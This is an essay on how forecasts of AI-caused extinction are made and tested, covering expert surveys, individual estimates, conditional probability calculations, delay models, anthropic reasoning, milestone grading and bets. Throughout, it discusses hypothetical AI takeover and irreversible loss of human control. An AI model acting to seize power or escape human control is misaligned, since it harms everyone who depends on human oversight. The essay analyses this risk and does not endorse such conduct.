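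The lower row also shows how much these experts disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. It is conditional on AI as good as the best humans existing by 2030, yet the experts place nine of the ten percentage points of extinction risk after 2030, and half of the total after 2050. If such AI soon led to superintelligence, and superintelligence killed everyone within months, nearly all of the risk would come early. The median expert seems either to expect the danger to continue for decades or to doubt that human-level AI leads quickly to something much stronger.

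These figures are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, not for extinction. Such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people but could leave billions alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of one by 2100 at 12%, four times their figure for extinction. The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack in July and METR's report in November, either of which may have changed some members' views.

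### Individual statements in 2026

The best-known figures are personal estimates by a few people. The table includes an older estimate by Hinton, for comparison, and one by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who rejects the warnings.

| Who and when | Event | Window | Probability | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None ("could") | None |
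| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% | None |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | One year | Maybe 20% | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over | 6 to 12 months | "Pretty severe risk" | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | One year | 1 in 3 | Nobody slows down |
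| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over | No date | About 50% | Companies build AI as fast as they can |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | Thirty years | 10% to 20% | None |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | None |
| Huang, September 2026 | The end of the world | By 2030 | 0% | None |

Coxon's sentence begins "The people building AI earnestly believe", so it describes other people's opinions, and it gives no probability. The 10% figure came from Hubinger, who replied within minutes. The Los Angeles Times article *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes both men correctly but later attributes the figure to Coxon. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 makes the same mistake in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

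Hubinger's wording is slightly ambiguous. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it is >10% within the next decade". He presumably means there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. A more than 10% chance that AI will become able to do so would be a much weaker claim. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) can be read either way.

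In response to the AI Futures Project's November update, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told readers he estimated a 20% chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop them "from going about life normally". This covers much more than extinction. Readers might be dead or enslaved, or living through a major war or the release of a bioweapon. A regional war started with the help of AI could disrupt many readers' lives in this way and leave nearly everyone in the world alive.

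Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes this statement in full and asks why safety researchers sound so calm. He writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed in a 10% to 50% chance of human extinction next year. But neither researcher he quotes gave such a figure. Hubinger's was for ten years, and Shlegeris's was not for extinction. Their calm may puzzle Wennerberg partly because he misread their estimates.

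Christiano's warnings became more specific during the autumn. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November he gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him on a severe risk within 6 to 12 months, and quotes Patel's summary of the 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year.

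According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. A headline saying he sees a 50% chance of takeover within a year would combine the 50% from this estimate with the one-year window from a different one.

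Hinton's estimate has stayed about the same while the period it covers has shortened from thirty years to ten. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked him about Hubinger's figure for a single decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Hinton said nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% did not seem unreasonable. At a constant rate, 10% per decade would be about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), which is above his earlier range.

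He could reconcile the two by expecting most of the danger to come early. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. But he also offers a simpler explanation in Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (October 2026). He says that nobody knows how serious the risk is, and that the purpose of giving numbers is to convey that it is serious. He adds that people who hear of a 10% chance that a bus will crash do not get on it. Someone who uses 10% this way has no strong reason to change it when the estimate covers a different period.

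Reporters have given Hinton's usual 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction, of takeover and, in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, of "catastrophic harm". In that article, Hinton calls the range more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

That story sets his range against Huang's 0%, but the two men were answering different questions. In Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*, Huang says that 2030 will not be the end of the world. Someone could agree with him almost completely about 2030 and still give extinction a 10% chance by 2036, if they expected dangerous AI to arrive in the early 2030s. Huang clearly does not think this, since he also dismisses the longer-term warnings. His 0% is still a far more confident forecast than that of the superforecasters in 2022, who gave extinction by 2030 a very small but nonzero probability.

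### Counting from the arrival of powerful AI

Christiano's most careful numbers are older and have no calendar dates. In his April 2023 post "My views on 'doom'", he estimated what would happen within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because AI takes over | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
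| Most humans die for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way, including all of the above | 46% |

The 20% covers the years up to 2040 if powerful AI arrives in 2030, and the years up to 2070 if it arrives in 2060. Christiano could therefore move his expected arrival date by thirty years without changing any number in the table. Something like this seems to have happened, as Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the world Christiano described in November 2026 was, apart from the timing, remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016.

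The post is also unusual in separating outcomes that other estimates merge. Christiano's figure for the same ten years is 11%, 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome a reporter calls "doom". He put the total chance of AI takeover at 22%, twice his figure for takeovers that kill most people, so he thought there was about an even chance that most people would survive a takeover, at least at first. The 20% is his probability that most people die, not that humanity goes extinct, because some people could survive.

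Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22% in 2023 and at about 50% in 2026, but the two estimates rest on different assumptions. The 2023 figure allowed for whatever precautions he expected people to take, while the 2026 figure assumes that they build AI as fast as they can. His views may have changed a lot or fairly little.

AI Impacts also used the event-relative form. In 2023 its median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. On that view, a ten-year window like Christiano's may well end before there is any superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval between the two, so the same ten years would include most of the danger.

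### Merged outcomes, small numbers and selected people

The AI Impacts question joins extinction and severe disempowerment with "or", so nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5% or 10% is for extinction. A respondent who expects everyone to die could give a high number, and so could one who thinks AI will probably take control and treat people well. Portfolio warns its readers about this, but most reports of the survey do not.

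Some studies count outcomes far less severe than extinction as "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, in which they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030 if people carried on as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so a risk could qualify through financial damage alone. The study provides almost no information about extinction, although its deadline and percentage resemble those in Anthropic's warnings.

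People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment, from the same research as the Persuasion Tournament, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included the odds of other rare events as examples, the answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Someone who has never compared 1% with one in a million may choose 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind.

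Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents would change their answers so drastically, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This is some evidence that more thought would not lower the estimates, but people who already believed the risk was high had more reason to think about it.

Experts in a field can also misjudge when things will happen. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' predictions in the 2022 survey with what happened. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five of its milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would be able to win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges Alexander consulted agreed that it had reached that level in 2019. These questions were about tasks the researchers knew, and they had checkable answers.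 Extinction by 2100 is harder to predict, and no one has practice predicting it.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The study attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend such a talk, and partly to small changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

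The direction of selection bias among the researchers is less obvious. Worried people may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI's future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that such surveys may also include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates for advanced AI too early. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts round probably has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey recruits from.

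The people who made the individual statements are in the news entirely because of selection. Hubinger and Shlegeris chose to work on AI safety, presumably because they already thought the danger was large, and a colleague who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% would have had little reason to reply to Coxon. Hubinger and Shlegeris also know more about the newest systems than most survey respondents do. Their figures are evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but averaging them would not give an estimate for the field.

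## Calculating a dated probability from a conditional one

Anyone who has a view on when superintelligence will arrive, and on how likely it is to kill everyone if it does, can calculate a dated probability of extinction. For each year up to the deadline, they take the chance that superintelligence first arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance that everyone is then dead by the deadline. Adding up the results gives the chance that superintelligence kills everyone in time. With T for the deadline and t for the year of arrival:

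P(everyone dead by T) = Σ P(arrival in t) × P(everyone dead by T, given arrival in t)

The Σ sums the products for every year t up to T. This counts nothing twice, because superintelligence can first arrive in only one year. The lag makes the second factor smaller for years close to the deadline. The formula leaves out other causes of extinction, which a forecaster has to add separately.

### A worked example

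The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if nobody halts development, and a 70% chance that nobody does. The chance that it arrives by then is 56% (70% of 80%). Suppose also that the lag is under a year, so an AI that arrives by then and kills everyone does so by the end of 2036. If the danger is the same whatever the year of arrival, the sum reduces to a single multiplication. The last column shows the result if the 80% falls to 40%.

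| Chance that everyone dies if superintelligence arrives | Extinction by 2036, with 80% arrival | Extinction by 2036, with 40% arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

Halving the chance of arrival halves all the dated probabilities. A longer lag also lowers them. With a three-year lag, only arrivals by the end of 2033 would count. If the chance of arrival by then was 60%, the 53% would fall to 40%.

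Multiplying 80% by 70% is correct only if 70% is the chance that nobody halts development in the cases where superintelligence would otherwise arrive by 2035. Fast progress might frighten governments into acting, which would make a halt more likely in those cases. If all of the 30% chance of a halt fell in those cases, the chance of a halt given fast progress would be 37.5%, and the top figure would fall from 53% to 47.5%.

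### Working backwards from Soares's estimate

The same multiplication shows what someone must believe to give a particular dated probability. Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have a decade. According to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news story that cites The Times, he also gave an undated estimate of "at least 95%" for extinction if current trends continue. As with MIRI's "upward of 90%", his probability of extinction given that superintelligence arrives should be at least as high as this estimate.

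If that chance is 95% and nothing else kills everyone, he must put the chance of arrival without a successful halt above about 53% (50 ÷ 95). If he is certain that superintelligence would be fatal, the figure is 50%, so moving from 95% to certainty makes little difference. Superintelligence must also arrive early enough for everyone to die before the decade ends.

Soares must also think a successful halt within the decade is less likely than not. If he gave a halt a 25% chance, he would need to think superintelligence had a more than 70% chance of arriving in that time without one. If he gave a halt a 50% chance, he could not reach his estimate even if he were certain that superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Gioino reports that Soares compared his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but not of which piece would checkmate him. Most of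 the uncertainty in his dated estimate must therefore be about whether and when someone builds superintelligence.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the danger into premises about the years up to 2070. They can be condensed to three. The first is that people become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. The second is that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The third is that unsafe systems take power from humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the premises and got about 5%, or roughly 1% to 40% with lower and higher inputs.

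In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The last two multiply to about 90%, which is his implied chance of catastrophe once such systems are feasible. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

Soares thought even 77% was slightly too low, and suspected that he had not fully allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy". People who split an event into many steps tend to give each step a moderate probability, which makes the product very small. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. People also often forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. The formula above has few steps, but a forecaster can still make this mistake by letting doubts about arrival lower the second factor.

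### What a dated number can hide

A forecaster who learns that chips will be scarce for a decade should give extinction by 2036 a lower probability, but has no reason to change their mind about what superintelligence would do. In 2025 the AI Futures Project made its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it made them earlier. For the same reason, neither change was evidence for or against the book's claim.

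A low dated probability can also come from someone who thinks superintelligence is almost certainly fatal. Suppose one forecaster gives it only a 6% chance of arriving by 2035, after allowing for a halt, and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it does. Their forecast for extinction by 2036 is 5.7%, nearly the same as the 5.6% in the bottom row of the table. The forecaster in that row thinks superintelligence will probably arrive by then and probably not kill everyone.

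These two forecasters agree about 2036 but disagree about almost everything else. If a company built superintelligence tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 95% and the second's to 10%. Asking them about 2100 as well would reveal much of the disagreement. If both were sure that superintelligence would arrive by then and that its danger would stay the same, they would answer 95% and 10%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade could come from either kind of view.

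### When the risk depends on the date

The calculation so far assumes that superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it was built. On that assumption, a ten-year halt starting now would remove nearly all the risk before 2036, but superintelligence built in 2046 would be as likely to kill everyone as if it were built today. The halt would give people ten more years of life, but it would not change humanity's chance of surviving in the end unless it became permanent.

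Many writers expect the danger to fall as researchers learn more. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 37% for a superintelligence built in 2035 and would reach zero after about fifty years.

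McAleese could not measure the effects that might slow or speed up progress, so the straight line is a compromise between them. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would slow progress later. But the number of researchers is growing, and their experiments become more useful as the systems they study become more like the first superintelligence.

Delay can also increase other risks, because a safe superintelligence might prevent many other disasters and waiting for it leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up while the world remains vulnerable, and step risk, which comes all at once with a particular event. Asteroids are a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, far less than the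 one point that McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove. On these numbers, delay would stop being worthwhile only if dangers such as engineered pathogens added more than a point a year.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model in which the danger depends on how much researchers have learned about safety. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which lasts eighteen months at full speed. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. If the hazards add up to H over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

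P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75%, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project.

Gan compares this with a policy in which a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Because its supply of computing power keeps growing, the company can later maintain that pace with a smaller share of the supply and use the rest for safety. With a delay of no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. The effect is smaller in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses a similar model. There, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Applying that cut to all of Gan's hazard would reduce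 H to about 0.5 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 39%, not counting any danger during the extra year.

Time alone does not reduce risk in these models. A year in which nobody learned anything about safety would only give existing systems another year to cause harm. Gan also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so the 8% follows from certain assumptions and is weak evidence about the real world. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which some people could survive.

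Kokotajlo's views also depend heavily on how people use the time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at about 15%. Under current conditions, Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. The plan also makes research public and has AI systems at the level of human experts work on alignment, so the delay alone doesn't account for the difference. AI Futures Project gives something like this plan only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

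Soares also expects the odds to improve with time. When Carlsmith asked in 2021 how the numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070, Soares replied that they would be much better. This is consistent with the book's claim, which covers only superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding. But a dated forecast has to cover every method that people might use by the deadline. Suppose there is an even chance that companies still use current methods in 2045, and that current methods carry a 95% risk and other methods a 20% risk. The risk to use in the formula for that year is then 57.5%. Even someone who fully accepts the book's claim needs another source for the 20% and for the chance that methods change.

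### Popper on prediction and prophecy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional scientific predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, which state only that Y will take place. He thought that science typically makes conditional predictions. A scientist can derive an unconditional one by adding a statement that the condition holds. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever and knows how the disease develops can predict that the patient will get a rash.

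The formula for a dated probability combines the conditional probability, which corresponds to the doctor's knowledge of the disease, with the arrival forecast, which corresponds to the diagnosis. The doctor can examine the patient today, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so whether the condition will hold must also be predicted.

Popper argued that long-term prophecies can follow from conditional predictions only in systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is close enough to this for astronomers to predict eclipses far ahead, but the conditions of human society keep changing and its most important events are new. He also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. The doubling times that the AI Futures Project extends into 2027 and 2028 are such trends, and a chip shortage or a treaty could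 end them.

He also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Both the date of superintelligence and the risk from one built in 2045 depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made. The book's claim avoids this objection because the condition "with current methods" limits it to what is known today.

Popper's arguments work best against someone who announces the year of extinction with certainty. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 claims much less, and can accept everything Popper says about society as a reason to spread the probability widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a critic, Hudelson, who contends that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. The conditional claim has the form that Popper preferred, but that doesn't make it reliable, because nobody has observed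 a superintelligence the way doctors have observed many cases of scarlet fever.

### Which decisions depend on which number

The decision whether to build superintelligence at all depends on the conditional probability and on how people weigh the possible gains against the deaths. The arrival date matters very little. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since aging and disease will kill everyone now alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and makes everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

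(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Even at Soares's 95%, launching would give people an average of 70 years instead of 40. Someone could therefore agree with Soares about the danger and still prefer building superintelligence now to never building it.

This result depends on Bostrom's decision to consider only people who already exist, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He leaves a wider analysis for later work. He also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait until the risk was lower. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries about being killed in an AI apocalypse before turning 65.

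How urgent a halt is depends on when the AI is expected to arrive as well as how dangerous it would be, because a treaty takes time to arrange. A government deciding whether to halt development should also use a probability that assumes no halt, since otherwise it would be relying on a decision it has not yet made. In the worked example, the 53% includes a 30% chance that someone stops development, and without that chance it would be 76%. Forecasts that assume nobody slows down, like those of the AI Futures Project, are better suited to this decision.

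How long a halt must last depends mostly on how quickly the risk falls. Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% would take forty years at McAleese's rate, while in Gan's calculation a delay of at most a year cuts it from 75% to 8%. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone, but thinks that large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers might finish the work in a few years. His plan lets the pause continue until alignment is solved. Still, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date.

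In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. A short delay is best if progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also if progress is very slow, because a long wait achieves little while people keep dying of other causes. The best delay is longest between these extremes, although never launching is best if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. For most of the values Bostrom tries, the best delay is less than ten years. Two people who agree that superintelligence launched today would probably kill everyone could therefore want halts of very different lengths if they disagree about the pace of safety research.

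Someone deciding whether to save for retirement needs the dated probability that includes the chance of a halt, because their savings have almost no effect on whether governments act. If they are 35 in 2026 and plan to retire at 67, they need an estimate for 2058, and a forecast for 2036 covers less than a third of that period. Private savings might also matter much less if superintelligence goes well. In Kokotajlo's plan, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest receive a citizens' dividend. But even someone who gave extinction before their retirement a 53% chance would be giving a 47% chance to a future in which they might need the money.

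## What would test a dated forecast

People can easily show that an unconditional, dated forecast of extinction was wrong, but nobody would be left to confirm that it was right. For example, a forecast that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 is wrong if anyone is still alive when 2031 begins.

Surviving one deadline can't refute a forecast that gives only a probability. People usually check probabilities by collecting many forecasts of the same kind and counting how often the events happen. But extinction can happen only once, and anyone who calculates a score will be living in a world where it hasn't happened. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After a year without extinction, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast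 of 0% scores 0. Huang gives the end of the world by 2030 a 0% chance, so his forecast will get the best possible score whenever anyone is alive to calculate it, however large the danger is.

### How much a survived year shows

Survival still counts for something. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this year at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and a reader finds them equally credible. The year passes and everyone lives. The first forecaster had given that outcome 80% and the second 99%, so the reader's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 45%:

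(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.447

If both forecasters repeat their figures every year and everyone survives for ten years, it falls to 11%.

Real forecasts are harder to test this way because forecasters mostly expect the danger to come later. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 55% chance within ten years, as someone who agrees with Soares might, but only a 2% chance in the first two. A skeptic gives it 1% for the decade and 0.1% for the first two years. A reader who starts out evenly divided should still have 49.5% confidence in the first forecast after two years without extinction, and 31% after ten.

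A dated extinction forecast combines assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive, how long afterward extinction would follow and how deadly the AI would be. Survival past the forecast date tests these assumptions together, so the survivors would need other evidence to tell which were wrong.

### The anthropic shadow

Some writers doubt that survival is evidence at all, since only survivors can observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this idea its name and a simple model. Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

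(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in track records for events that would certainly kill everyone. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and mentioned AI only in a list of man-made dangers.

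*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies the idea to forecasts. It answers Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong. The post replies that people can only find failed predictions, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If that is right, a reader who starts the year with 50% confidence in each forecaster should still have 50% confidence in each after surviving it.

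Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies eruptions on Earth but is in no danger from them. Jill could have observed the end of life on Earth, so nobody would deny that its survival is evidence for her. People on Earth have the same information as Jill, except that they know they are on Earth and she knows she is on Mars, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. If Jill were watching the two forecasters, she would lower her confidence in the pessimist to 45%, and people on Earth should do the same.

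Thomas also explains what went wrong with the factor of 5.5. Suppose Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog never barks, there were probably few heads. But once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted past eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none killed everyone. The factor of 5.5 measures how misleading the record would probably look to someone who already knew the true rate. Geologists instead know the record and want to estimate the rate. For them, survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias.

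A commenter on the *Failed Apocalypses* post made nearly the same argument with a coin and a painted tile. The post's author replied that someone can see a tile of either color, but nobody can observe being dead. Thomas's Martian example answers this objection, because the Martian could have observed either outcome and still reaches the same conclusion as people on Earth.

One step in Thomas's argument remains controversial. Some theories of probability begin with a person who doesn't yet know who they are among all the people who will ever live. Extinction would make that group smaller, so learning who they are can change the probability they should give to extinction. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't have to wait until that puzzle is solved. This seems right, because someone who survives a hundred rounds of Russian roulette should strongly suspect that the gun isn't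 loaded, even though they couldn't have observed their own death.

The dispute has made little difference to AI forecasts so far. The disputed update for one year is only from 50% to 45%, and it is smaller for forecasters who expect the danger later. People who want to test a dated forecast sooner have to check events that should happen before extinction.

### Grading the milestones of AI 2027

A detailed scenario can prove wrong long before the final events it predicts are due. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened and calculates a pace for each measurable quantity. A pace of 50% means the quantity grew half as fast as in the scenario. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%.

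| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over its American competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The pace leads directly to new dates. In the scenario, which begins in April 2025, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year, after 21 and 33 months. At 65% of the pace:

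21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The Project then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

By August 2026 the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project. But most of the mid-2026 story had not come true. The Project saw no sign that the Chinese government had brought the country's AI companies together into a single effort and given them much more computing power, as happens in the scenario. The leading American company is also supposed to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but the Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against AI agents. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind. Among the measured quantities, the largest error was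 in public attention to AI. The Project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this, since AI seems much more prominent than a year before.

These grades depend on many choices that the forecasters made themselves. In February they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. The graph the Project originally published contained an error, so either of two curves could count as its prediction for the length of tasks that AI can complete. Actual growth was slightly faster than one curve and a third slower than the other. In August the forecasters left out several older predictions, including the coding benchmarks for mid-2025, so part of the improvement since February may come from the change of method. They also counted public attention, which hardly affects how fast AI improves.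 Leaving it out would have made the forecast dates earlier.

The speedup that AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario in both gradings. After METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that the speedup was five months ahead. AI may really have sped up during the autumn, but some of the change is probably because the speedup is hard to measure.

Still, milestones can test a forecast much more sharply than survival can. Under the Project's August model, a speedup as large as the one METR's report implied had less than a 4% chance. If it had a 40% chance under a rival model, the report would favor the rival by at least ten to one. In the earlier example, surviving a year favors the skeptic over the pessimist by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about five to four.

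All these milestones test the arrival date. They don't test whether a superintelligence would kill anyone, and they provide very little evidence about the lag. The growth of robot factories would be a sensible test of the lag, but the period in which the story predicts it has not yet arrived.

Another well-known forecast has the same gap. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded many of his near-term claims, but in mid-2026 it still listed AGI by 2027 as "open", and his predictions of an intelligence explosion in 2027 to 2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s as "pending".

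### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a normal bet on extinction can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

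The bet works like a loan. Yudkowsky borrowed $100 for thirteen years and has to repay twice as much in real terms:

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year above inflation

A pessimist should find this bet attractive only if nobody else will lend at a lower rate, because a bank couldn't collect if the world ended either. An optimist who needed cash might also accept. The bet is therefore only a rough guide to what Yudkowsky believed, and the stakes were too small to matter much to either party.

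Several people have made similar bets since.

| Bettors | Terms | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Greg Colbourn | Caplan pays $250. Colbourn repays $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended. | 1 January 2030 |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn | Grilo gives €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive, they repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation. | End of 2027 |
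| Caplan and Holden Karnofsky | Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world changes dramatically, for better or worse. | End of 2044 |
| Two groups that include the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll | MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year. | End of 2033 |

Colbourn's bet with Grilo is the most revealing of the bets on extinction. He has to repay double after about three and a half years, an interest rate of more than 20% a year above inflation. Few people with other ways to raise money would borrow at that rate. When he made the bet in 2024, he thought that AGI was at most five years away and that it had about a 90% chance of killing everyone. Grilo put the chance of extinction at around one in ten million per year. Even if Colbourn has to pay, AGI could still arrive in 2028 or 2029, within the five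 years he gave it.

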